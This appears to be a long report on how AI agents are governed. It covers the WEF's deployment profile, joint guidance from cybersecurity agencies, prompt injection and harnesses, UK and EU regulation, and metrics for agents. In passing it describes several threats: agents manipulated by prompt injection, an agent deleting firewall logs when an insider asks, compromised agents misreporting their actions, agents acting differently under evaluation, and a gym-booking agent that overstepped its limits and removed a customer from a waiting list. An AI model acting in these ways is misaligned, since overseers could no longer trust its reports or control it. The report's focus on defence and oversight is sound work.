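Section C includes a register of events with significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational effects. Each entry records the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and who takes over the decision if there is a problem. For a refund above $200, the shop might record that it rarely recovers money paid by mistake, that the duty manager must approve the refund beforehand, and that the head of customer service decides any case the manager is unsure about.

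The WEF also allows checkpoints that use fixed software rules instead of a person, such as a rule that rejects a second refund on the same order. These rules can check every action, which leaves people more time for cases that need judgement. The register can also set financial limits on the agent itself, since repeated tool calls can run up large bills even if none of them is forbidden.

The register makes vague commitments specific enough that people can dispute whether they were kept. A shop that promises "human oversight of significant actions" can later claim that a $4,000 refund was not significant. An entry in the register for refunds above $200 would rule out that claim.

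#### What the profile adds to voluntary guidance

The profile partly addresses the objection that nobody can fail a voluntary framework with few thresholds. Each shop would have to write down its refund limit, name who approved it and connect it to a control. Similar shops could still choose very different limits, because the WEF sets neither the limits nor the evidence needed for each risk tier. An auditor could therefore find that a shop had broken its own rule, but not that the rule was too lax.

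The profile can also become out of date, for example if an engineer gives the refund agent access to another database and forgets to update Section C. The World Economic Forum wants the profile to become machine-readable so that software can enforce its rules directly and track changes between versions. Until then, the deployer has to compare the profile with the live system. One useful measure is the number of live permissions missing from the profile, which should be zero.

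All this takes considerable work for each deployment, and the WEF suggests less detail for experiments than for systems that a business depends on. It presents the profile as a new instrument and expects it to speed up deployment and reduce risk, but reports no results from organisations that have used it. The support for the profile is therefore mainly its reasoning, including the sensible requirement that each limit have a control. It is still unknown whether the profile prevents harm and how often staff fill it in mechanically.

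### When one agent calls another

Limiting one agent's permissions does little if that agent can ask a more powerful one to act for it. The World Economic Forum addresses this with a rule that a called agent may use only the permissions it shares with its caller.

Suppose the shop splits its refund work between two agents. A customer service agent may authorise refunds of up to $100, and a payments agent may pay refunds of up to $500. When the service agent calls the payments agent, the lower limit of $100 applies. Otherwise, a customer who tricked the service agent could get a refund of up to $500. In a longer chain, the lowest limit among all the agents applies.

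The overlap covers types of action as well as amounts. If the payments agent may email customers but the service agent may not, the payments agent can't send an email on the service agent's behalf. The shop may have created the payments agent to keep the service agent out of the payment system, and this rule still allows that because authority is separate from ability. The shop can authorise the service agent to request refunds of up to $100 without giving it a login to the payment system.

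The rule is hard to enforce because a payment system normally sees only the login of the agent that contacts it. In this case that is the payments agent, so the system would allow $500. Each request therefore has to include a record, which neither agent can alter, of which agent started it and what that agent may do. The shop also needs a limit on total refunds, or the service agent could request five refunds of $100 for the same customer.

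Even if every agent stays within its permissions, a group of agents can break a policy. For example, one agent might refund a damaged order while another sends a replacement, so the customer receives both. The WEF warns about such collective behaviour and treats agents that work together as one deployment for authorization. It has no general solution for agents that belong to different organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent whose approval rules conflict.

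### The security agencies' case for strict limits

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They argue that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. An attacker who takes over an agent, or a tool it relies on, gains whatever access the agent has. The agencies divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical case:

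| Risk | The agencies' example | Recommended limits that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, then alters contracts and approves payments | Minimum permissions; temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from when it started, so an attacker who controls one component can keep using old approvals | Check identity and permission at every request |
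| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | No write access to logs; a person reviews any request to delete them |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until resources run short. One then picks a malicious tool, and false information spreads | Approved tools only; isolation between agents; limits on resource use |
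| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which decision caused it | A unified log of exchanges between agents |

The insider in the behaviour example was not one of the staff with special privileges, but the agent had permission to delete the logs and did so when told to. Security specialists call this failure a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted system to use its own privileges on their behalf. The WEF's overlap rule would prevent it if the deployer applied the rule to people as well as agents, because the agent would then have only the permissions it shared with the insider.

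The agencies' recommendations on identity are stricter than IMDA's. The agencies say other systems should refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted register, and operators should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. They also say an agent should never be able to change its own privileges. If it passes authority to another agent without specific approval, that authority should expire and leave a record.

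The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge how risky it is. If the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. Several independent monitoring systems should check the agent's reports against the logs, because a compromised agent can misreport its own actions.

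Some of their other recommendations rely on AI to check AI. They suggest using a second agent to compare new tasks with policy, and requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. The WEF, by contrast, does not allow any critical limit to depend solely on AI oversight. A second agent can be a useful extra layer, but agents that run on the same model are not independent reviewers, because the same malicious email could deceive all of them.

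The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process before automating it. The agencies don't define "low-risk". A $20 refund probably qualifies, but an agent that reads customers' addresses to process it may be handling sensitive data.

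The guidance would be more persuasive with figures on how often such failures happen, but the agencies give none, and their examples are invented. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked a real case, the gym-booking incident, to the behaviour risks in its guidance. The agent had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and could not restore the customer it had removed from the waiting list. A profile written by the agent's user might have prohibited changes to other people's bookings, but a written instruction alone would not have prevented them. The natural place for that limit was the gym's own software. Technical limits therefore depend on the owners of the systems that agents access, as well as on deployers.

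### Harnesses and common standards

The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, enforces many of these limits. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects anything outside itself. When the refund agent's model writes a request to pay $300, the harness can block the request before it reaches the payment system.

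A harness can also make an agent more capable. In a July update on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models with a good harness can find security weaknesses about as well as the best models. A deployer that reviews an agent only when it replaces the model would therefore miss a harness upgrade that makes the agent much more capable without changing its written permissions.

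The Australian Signals Directorate later published separate guidance on how agentic AI harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the directorate says there is no fix for prompt injection and urges organisations to put controls in the harness. A specialist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had made a similar argument, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The specialist considers language models "inherently confusable" and says organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete cure. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

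If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious instruction, a deployer should assume that some attacks will succeed and enforce limits outside the model on what they can achieve. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly advises deployers to use sandboxes, minimum permissions and other controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. But a hard limit only caps the damage. If a customer persuades the refund agent to pay a false claim for $150, the shop loses the money even though the agent stayed within its $200 limit.

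Deployers don't yet have a common standard for these controls. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general, but in early 2026 the agency launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols. The law firm Pillsbury expects the initiative to cover security controls, identity and permissions, testing, and how agents from different suppliers work together. NIST set a 9 March deadline for comments on securing agents and planned sessions in April to hear about obstacles to adopting AI in finance, health care and education.

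A related NIST project on agents' identities has published a concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, on how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents. The paper may lead to a practical demonstration, which would help with Section D of the WEF's profile, where the WEF assumes that a company's identity system can manage an agent's access to every tool.

NIST has also been working on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular types of system. Its August 2025 proposal for AI overlays included one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. Unlike the WEF's profile, an overlay could give two shops the same starting list of controls. NIST's frameworks are not binding, but Pillsbury notes that they often influence what buyers and supervisors expect. The consultations in early 2026 were a preliminary stage of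 the work and produced no standard that an auditor could use to judge a deployer's choices.

### Should good results earn an agent more authority?

Section E of the WEF's profile sets promotion gates, which specify the evidence a deployer needs before it widens an agent's permissions or autonomy. The deployer has to run new evaluations, show that the agent has been stable in live use and obtain new approvals under Section G. The evidence should cover the quality of the agent's work as well as its safety, and might include accuracy, completion rate or a comparison with human performance. The shop might raise the refund agent's limit from $200 to $500 after six months of good results. The WEF sets no pass mark, so how strict a gate is depends on the deployer.

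The security agencies are closer to this position than their advice about low-risk tasks suggests. They too recommend phased deployment, gradual increases in autonomy and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw access. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

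The WEF and the agencies disagree about what has to improve before an agent takes on riskier work. For the WEF, it is the record of the particular deployment. The agencies also want the field as a whole to improve. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They do not specify how to recognise maturity, so their condition is hard to meet or test.

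The World Economic Forum compares earned authority to taking on a new employee, whose responsibilities grow as trust develops. The argument for this approach is that a deployer learns most from watching its own agent do the actual job. A general standard can't account for a particular shop's customers or the quality of its order records. Keeping every agent on low-risk tasks would also prevent anyone from learning how agents perform on harder ones.

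The comparison between agents and employees is weaker than it looks. The WEF itself notes that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any incentive to protect a reputation. Past results are also less reliable as evidence, because a careful employee is likely to stay careful, while an update to an agent's model, prompt, tools or harness can make its record a poor guide to its future behavior. The agencies add that evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when being evaluated.

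A good record justifies less extra authority than it may seem to. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of $100 and makes 3,000 refunds, none of them wrongful. A common statistical rule is to divide three by the number of error-free trials, so the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each error loses at most $100, so the expected loss is below 10 cents per refund. If the shop raises the limit to $500, that bound rises to 50 cents, and the shop would need 15,000 error-free refunds in total to bring it back to 10 cents.

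That calculation also assumes that large refunds go wrong as often as small ones, which is doubtful. Fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent that can pay $500, so a clean record at $100 may partly reflect a lack of serious attacks. The shop could gather better evidence by letting the agent propose larger refunds while an employee makes each decision, though some attackers may wait until the agent can approve those refunds itself.

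Letting an agent earn more authority is reasonable when a hard limit caps the loss and someone can reverse a mistake. The agencies' caution is more convincing for irreversible actions and sensitive data. A single failure in these cases could outweigh years of savings, and a clean record on easier work is poor evidence that the agent won't fail here.

A comparison across many deployments could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could take agents that had passed the same promotion gate, widen the authority of a random half and leave the rest at their old limits. They would then compare wrongful actions and losses in the two groups for long enough to include model updates and real attacks. If losses after promotion stayed close to what the earlier records predicted, the WEF's approach would have good support. If losses rose sharply despite clean records, deployers would have reason to keep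 agents on low-risk work until evaluations improved. Nobody should run this experiment with irreversible, high-stakes actions. The best evidence for those would come from sandboxed attacks and pooled reports of near misses.

Testing how well the technical limits withstand attack would also help. If skilled testers could often deceive the model but never get past the payment system's limit, a deployer could estimate its worst loss without trusting the model. Whether to raise the limit would then be more like an ordinary business decision about how much loss to accept. If testers could also get past the limit, a written permission would be a poor guide to what the agent might do.

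Neither the WEF nor the agencies provide such a comparison. Organisations that use the profile would collect some of the data needed for one, since they record incidents, near misses and every change in authority in Section F, but the WEF doesn't ask them to publish that data.

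## The case for applying existing law to agents

Some regulators argue that agents don't need separate rules, because the law already places duties on firms and named people whatever tools they use. If the online shop's refund agent refuses a refund that a customer is legally entitled to, the shop has broken consumer law, just as it would have if an employee had refused. The shop's own written permissions don't change that. UK regulators have applied this argument to agents since late 2025, and the EU AI Act applies to agents through general duties that don't mention them.

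### Why regulators rely on existing duties

Existing law has the practical advantage of not requiring an agreed definition of an agent. A duty not to mislead customers applies equally whether they are dealing with a chatbot, an agent or a human sales assistant. Existing law also has inspectors, courts and penalties to enforce it, which voluntary guidance lacks.

Existing law also applies from the day a product goes on sale. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer law, said that personal agents fall under the same consumer protection rules as any other product. Firms must describe them clearly, include the key information and offer fair terms.

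In *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, Sheldon Mills argued that neither the FCA nor anyone else should rush to write rules. More than 20 frontier models had come out since the work began in late 2025, so a detailed rule drafted at the start might have been out of date by the end. Mills thought the FCA's existing outcomes-based approach was the right foundation. The regulator specifies the results that customers should get, and firms work out how to deliver them.

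The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the Mills Review found the current framework strong but expected growing pressure on several parts of it as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. These parts include the rules on senior managers and the boundary between regulated and unregulated business. The review therefore recommended adapting the framework gradually. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the two main regimes stay as they are, but the FCA will review the regulatory boundary within three to six months.

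### What the FCA expects of firms

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the FCA's expectations for regulated firms such as banks, and for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. These expectations rely mainly on two regimes that predate agents, as the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, had indicated they would in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

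The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get and fix problems. The senior managers regime makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the responsible executive for not taking steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The firm and the executive keep these responsibilities even if the firm buys the agent from a supplier.

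Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a bank's agent moves customers' savings between accounts, and an employee investigates any unusual transfer. This may work well on an ordinary day, but if bad news leads the agent to propose 20,000 transfers within minutes, the employee can't investigate them all.

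The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and who would be liable for them. This is the reverse of the problem that the World Economic Forum's profile addresses, because the bank needs to know the limits of an agent that it did not configure and whose permissions it may never see.

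The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that, six days after the November expectations, the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers and outlined good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of both from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. These examples help firms judge their own arrangements without requiring any particular one.

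#### When a technology provider needs authorisation

A company that has never thought of itself as a financial firm may need the FCA's permission to offer an agent, depending on what the agent does. An app that only shows general information about savings accounts may need no authorisation. Once it can start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, its provider has to work out which of those activities the law regulates. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice as activities that may need authorisation.

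Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling a business a technology provider does not put it outside regulation, because Parliament sets the boundary of what is regulated. The FCA can intervene against unauthorised services and says it will do so if necessary.

The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the FCA's remit, because the shop is only returning its own customers' money. But if the shop lets the same agent offer customers a lender's instalment loan, it may be acting as a credit broker. Adding one tool can therefore change which law applies, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. The FCA expects companies to repeat the assessment as their products gain functions, and it plans to keep assessing agentic services itself.

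Language models make it harder to tell where regulated advice begins. The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions can be complex when a model relies on personalised context. An agent with access to a customer's salary, debts and plans may turn a general remark about pensions into something close to regulated advice, even if nobody at the company decided to offer advice. The provider would have to sample conversations to detect this, because the change is in what the agent writes and a count of its tools would not reveal it.

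### The four regulators' joint position

A personal agent can raise questions of consumer law, financial regulation and data protection in a single task. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commission (ICO), issued a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents and how the regulators would work together as use grows.

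The statement followed an earlier discussion paper, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*. The law firm Ashurst notes that the paper places systems on five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, with the last two still largely theoretical. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the regulators also wanted auditable records, agents that access only the data they need, and clear thresholds for handing decisions to people. Human involvement in significant decisions had to be more than a rubber stamp. The regulators leave firms to set the thresholds.

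On 16 November the four regulators sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". This is a weakness of relying on existing duties, because regulators can enforce them after a launch but may have little chance to examine a product beforehand unless it needs authorisation.

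### The Information Commission's questions

In January 2026 the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. On 8 October its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). By then the regulator had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*.

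The ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

The call contained 30 questions, some very specific. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) mentions six-part identifiers for agents, tamper-evident logs (which show whether anyone has altered them), and session isolation (which keeps one user's data out of another's session). Each could become a simple check. For example, a tester could alter a copy of the log to see whether the system detects the change, or plant a made-up address in one session and look for it in others.

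These questions complicate the claim that existing law is enough. Heaton tells small businesses that they are responsible and that the company that built the tool mostly is not. Yet the ICO is still gathering evidence on controllership, or who carries the data protection duty. With a personal agent, the user sets the goal, the provider designs the system, and outside services hold some of the data. Applying the existing duty to these arrangements takes new work, which the ICO is already doing sector by sector. For example, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) covers how existing data protection law applies to agents in online advertising.

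### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the EU AI Act nor its later reforms expressly address agents. But the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, since it covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The heaviest duties depend on how a system is used. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, though the shop must still make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. An agent that the shop uses to rank job applicants is high-risk, even if it runs on the same model and has fewer tools.

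General-purpose agents don't fit this scheme well, because the Act relies on the purpose intended by the *provider*, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Suppose a provider sells an office assistant for email and scheduling, and the shop instructs it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. By writing a few sentences in a prompt, a small shop could therefore take on obligations that the Act's drafters designed mainly for software companies.

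Five articles matter most for measurement:

| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Test results, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance |
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events that help people to spot risks and monitor its operation | Nothing directly, but the logs supply data for other measures |
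| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | Nothing explicit, although the oversight must be effective |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life | Accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions along with the metrics used |
| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers with real authority, monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a serious risk | Whatever the deployer chooses to monitor; it must also keep logs under its control for at least six months |

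Articles 9 and 15 require someone to produce numbers, while Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. A provider can satisfy much of Article 14 by building an override button, explaining the system clearly and warning about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The article gives no test for whether an overseer would actually notice a bad decision, so the Act is more precise about the system's accuracy than about the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

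Even the measurable articles leave the important choices open, such as how accurate a recruitment agent must be and which errors to count. An agent might rank applicants well but email rejections to the wrong people. If the provider's accuracy metric covers only the ranking, that failure won't affect the score.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet, so most of the Act's requirements to measure anything about a high-risk agent are not yet in force. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025, the duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI since August 2026.

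### When governments use agents

Unlike a dissatisfied customer, someone applying for a benefit or a licence usually can't go to another provider. In September 2026, officials from several countries discussed governments' use of agents in *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). They argued that agents could bring real value to public services, but that agents' capabilities were developing faster than the governance needed to keep them safe, secure and trustworthy. The officials wrote in their own names and did not state the OECD's official view.

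Agents may develop differently in countries with different legal and administrative traditions, which supports using each country's own public law. Under that law, officials already have to act within their powers and often have to give reasons. But a duty to give reasons is harder to apply when a person sets only the goal and boundaries and the agent chooses the steps. A benefits office could name the official responsible for a refusal and still be unable to explain how the agent reached it.

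Governments also have to deal with agents that citizens use to access public services. Loosemore points out that no senior figure in the UK government appears to have published a position on this, and argues that the norms should not simply follow those for online shopping. A personal agent that enters the wrong income on a benefit claim could leave its user in debt or facing an investigation, a much more serious problem than ordering the wrong shoes.

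### Is Singapore's framework the only one?

In July 2026 Raji and Bashir wrote that Singapore's framework appeared to be the only formal one that explicitly addresses agentic AI, and that neither the EU nor the United States had introduced one. They are right that the AI Act has no part dedicated to agents. But they reviewed peer-reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, so they would have missed most official texts published in 2026.

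The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States and three other countries issued their joint guidance in May, and the CMA issued guidance earlier in the year on using agents in line with consumer law. Japan added material on agents to its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business in March. China's internet regulator and two other national bodies issued policy opinions in May on the orderly use and development of agents. South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January, has no separate category for agents but requires human oversight of high-impact uses.

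The claim holds only in a narrow sense. Singapore's framework is unusual in covering all aspects of managing agents, from risk assessment to staff training, in every sector. Most of the other texts deal with one type of risk, apply one body of law or cover agents as part of AI in general. Official expectations still apply outside Singapore, which a deployer who took the claim literally might miss.

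### What existing law may miss

Some legal tests assume that a person is reading and deciding. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, warned the FCA that the legal standard of caution for consumers may become obsolete once agents act for them. If an advertisement that the customer may never have seen misleads an agent into buying the wrong insurance, it is unclear whether the test should be what a careful person would have understood or what the agent understood.

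An agent may also serve someone other than its user. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds that developers and deployers are not required to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a payment for steering users towards one seller, and have no standard way to do so. It proposes a duty of loyalty, especially in areas such as finance and health care. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), a draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning that it puts the user's interests first.

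Neither proposal requires replacing existing law. Lawyers and trustees already owe duties of loyalty, and a legislature could extend a similar duty to the companies that provide agents. But lawmakers would have to act to create that duty, so existing duties do not cover everything. These duties cover familiar harms, such as misleading customers or mishandling their data, much better than harms that depend on an agent acting as an intermediary between a person and a market.

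### Duties without numbers

The more common objection is that legal duties don't set a definite standard for deployers to meet. A bank that must avoid "foreseeable harm" doesn't know whether one wrong transfer in 10,000 is acceptable. An industry commentator argued in Retail Banker International that outcomes become harder to prove as AI takes on more decisions, and that without clearer guidance the Consumer Duty could become a way to pass responsibility to firms while setting them "an impossible task". Some members of the finance industry body TheCityUK wanted illustrative examples from the FCA, while others wanted clarification only where someone had shown a problem.

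Supporters of applying existing law argue that uniform numerical standards would be worse. An error rate that is acceptable for drafting emails would be reckless for pension transfers, and a firm that meets an official number may stop looking for harm that the number leaves out. An executive named as responsible has a personal reason to look for that harm. Compare the Cloud's *FCA Mills Review signals AI is now part of the financial system* also quotes an industry view that an entirely new rulebook could become outdated.

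Reasonable care can sometimes produce a number, too. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B < P × L*

Suppose one in 200 of the refund agent's refusals is wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the customer the full amount. An employee can check a refusal for $1 and always catches any mistake. The expected loss from refusing a $100 refund is 50 cents, so the check costs more than it saves. Above $200, the expected loss exceeds $1 and the shop should check. If only one refusal in 1,000 were wrong, the shop should check only refusals above $1,000.

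Courts seldom apply the formula this mechanically, and usually consider it only after someone has been harmed. Still, it shows that two shops can take equal care and correctly choose different limits, which supports the case against uniform figures. It also shows that neither shop can justify its limit without knowing its agent's error rate. Firms must therefore still measure under the outcomes approach, but they choose the measure themselves, and a firm that measures badly may sincerely believe that its customers are doing well.

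Personal accountability also depends on comparable figures. To hold an executive responsible, the FCA must be able to say what a reasonable person in that job would have done. If nobody knows what error rate, level of monitoring or response time is normal for a bank's agent, the executive can argue that the bank's arrangements were reasonable, and the FCA will have little to compare them with. Comparable figures would make the duty easier to enforce even if the FCA never turned any of them into a threshold.

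One way to test whether the duties are clear enough would be to give the same case files to several FCA supervisors and several banks' compliance teams, without letting them confer. Each file would describe an agent, its controls and its results, and each supervisor and team would decide whether the bank had met the Consumer Duty. If they mostly agreed, firms would have a definite standard even without numerical thresholds. If they disagreed widely, the objection would be right, and the cases that divided them would show where the FCA most needs to set thresholds.

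Agreement would not prove that the duties protect anyone, since everyone could be relying on the same misleading evidence. The FCA could check this by sending test customers to banks' agents with requests whose correct outcome it already knows, then seeing how many of the agents' errors each bank's own monitoring detects. If a bank's monitoring caught most of them, the FCA would have good reason to let the bank choose its own measures. Naming an accountable executive would not be enough at a bank whose monitoring missed most of them, because the executive would be relying on its faulty figures.

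## The case for numerical indicators and how to build one

A deployer that has written its agent's permissions and understands its legal duties still has to judge regularly whether the agent is under control. Supporters of numerical indicators want it to base that judgment on a small set of figures, each with a threshold at which someone must act. Reading a log of 20,000 refunds is impractical, but it is easy to see that a figure that should be zero is six. By setting a threshold, the deployer also commits to a response before anyone has a motive to explain the figure away. If many deployers calculated the same figure in the same way, regulators could also compare them, which they cannot do now.

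Indicators need rules to measure against, so they supplement permissions and legal duties rather than replace them. The hard part is choosing meaningful figures and defensible thresholds. Three recent proposals have made more progress on the figures than on the thresholds.

### What the proposals count

The shortest list comes from health care. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, were concerned about agent sprawl, in which departments and vendors set up overlapping agents that nobody clearly owns and that keep their access after their work has ended. In January 2026 they proposed that hospital leaders track seven indicators:

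- The share of agents with a named, accountable owner in the hospital's register.
- The median time the hospital takes to revoke an agent's credentials after retiring it or changing its scope.
- The share of tool calls with a recorded policy decision, meaning an entry that shows whether the rules allowed the call and which version of the rules applied.
- The number of agents running without an active owner or approval.
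- The share of workflows that use only the minimum necessary patient data.
- The share of agents that have drifted from their approved policy, model, prompt or configuration.
- The rate of incidents that agents cause, such as misusing a tool or exposing patient data.

A hospital could calculate most of these indicators from a register and logs that it should keep anyway. The third is the most demanding because it requires a recorded policy decision, which shows that some control examined the request before the agent called a tool. An ordinary log entry shows only that the call happened. Six of the seven indicators measure structure or process, and only the incident rate measures outcomes.

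The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American health systems, developers and researchers, published a much longer list in July 2026. Prakash and colleagues look at a hospital's whole fleet of agents, but most of the dozens of metrics in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* assess how well one agent does its work. These are the most relevant to governance:

- *Policy-compliant task completion* is the number of tasks an agent completes without breaking any policy, divided by all the tasks in the evaluation. A refund agent that pays the right amount but looks up another customer's order on the way has completed the task and still fails.
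- *Constraint violation rate* is how often an agent breaks a safety, legal, ethical or workflow rule during tasks that prohibit certain behaviour.
- *Escalation rate* is the share of interactions that an agent passes to a person.
- *Errors-of-omission rate* is the share of tasks in which an agent failed to do or flag something that it should have.
- *Trace coverage* is the share of sessions with a complete record from start to finish.

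CHAI handles escalation well by separating reviews that policy requires, cases where an agent rightly stopped because of danger or uncertainty, and cases where a person had to rescue a task the agent should have managed. It counts only the rescues as failures. A hospital that tracked one combined rate and tried to reduce it might train its agent not to ask for help.

The third proposal, *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), written by three IBM employees, focuses on attacks and on stopping an agent. Its prompt-injection block rate is the share of attempted injections that the safeguards stop, and its hallucination-to-action rate is how often an agent acts on something its model made up. The interruptibility success rate is the share of attempts to pause, isolate or shut down an agent that work within a time limit. Exfiltration detection recall is the share of data leaks that the monitoring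 catches. This is hard to measure in live use because the total includes leaks that nobody noticed, but testers can plant leaks and count how many the monitoring finds.

Khan and colleagues then combine the results into a single Risk Coverage Score, which a deployer can weight by the severity and likelihood of each risk. A single score makes it easier to compare agents, but it also lets a good block rate make up for a poor interruptibility rate, so an agent that rejects most malicious emails could score well but still be unsafe because nobody can stop it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for documenting how reliable a bank's agent is, avoids this problem by keeping the metrics separate and setting pass-or-fail floors. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

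### Where the thresholds come from

Prakash and colleagues gave no thresholds in January. A later revision added them for four levels of maturity, from "ad-hoc" to "optimized", and stated the basis for each:

| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | Below 50% | At least 80% | At least 95% | At least 99% | Expert judgement |
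| Median time to revoke credentials | Over 30 days | At most 14 days | At most 7 days | At most 48 hours | Expert judgement |
| Tool calls logged | Below 25% | At least 60% | At least 85% | At least 95% | Regulatory expectation |
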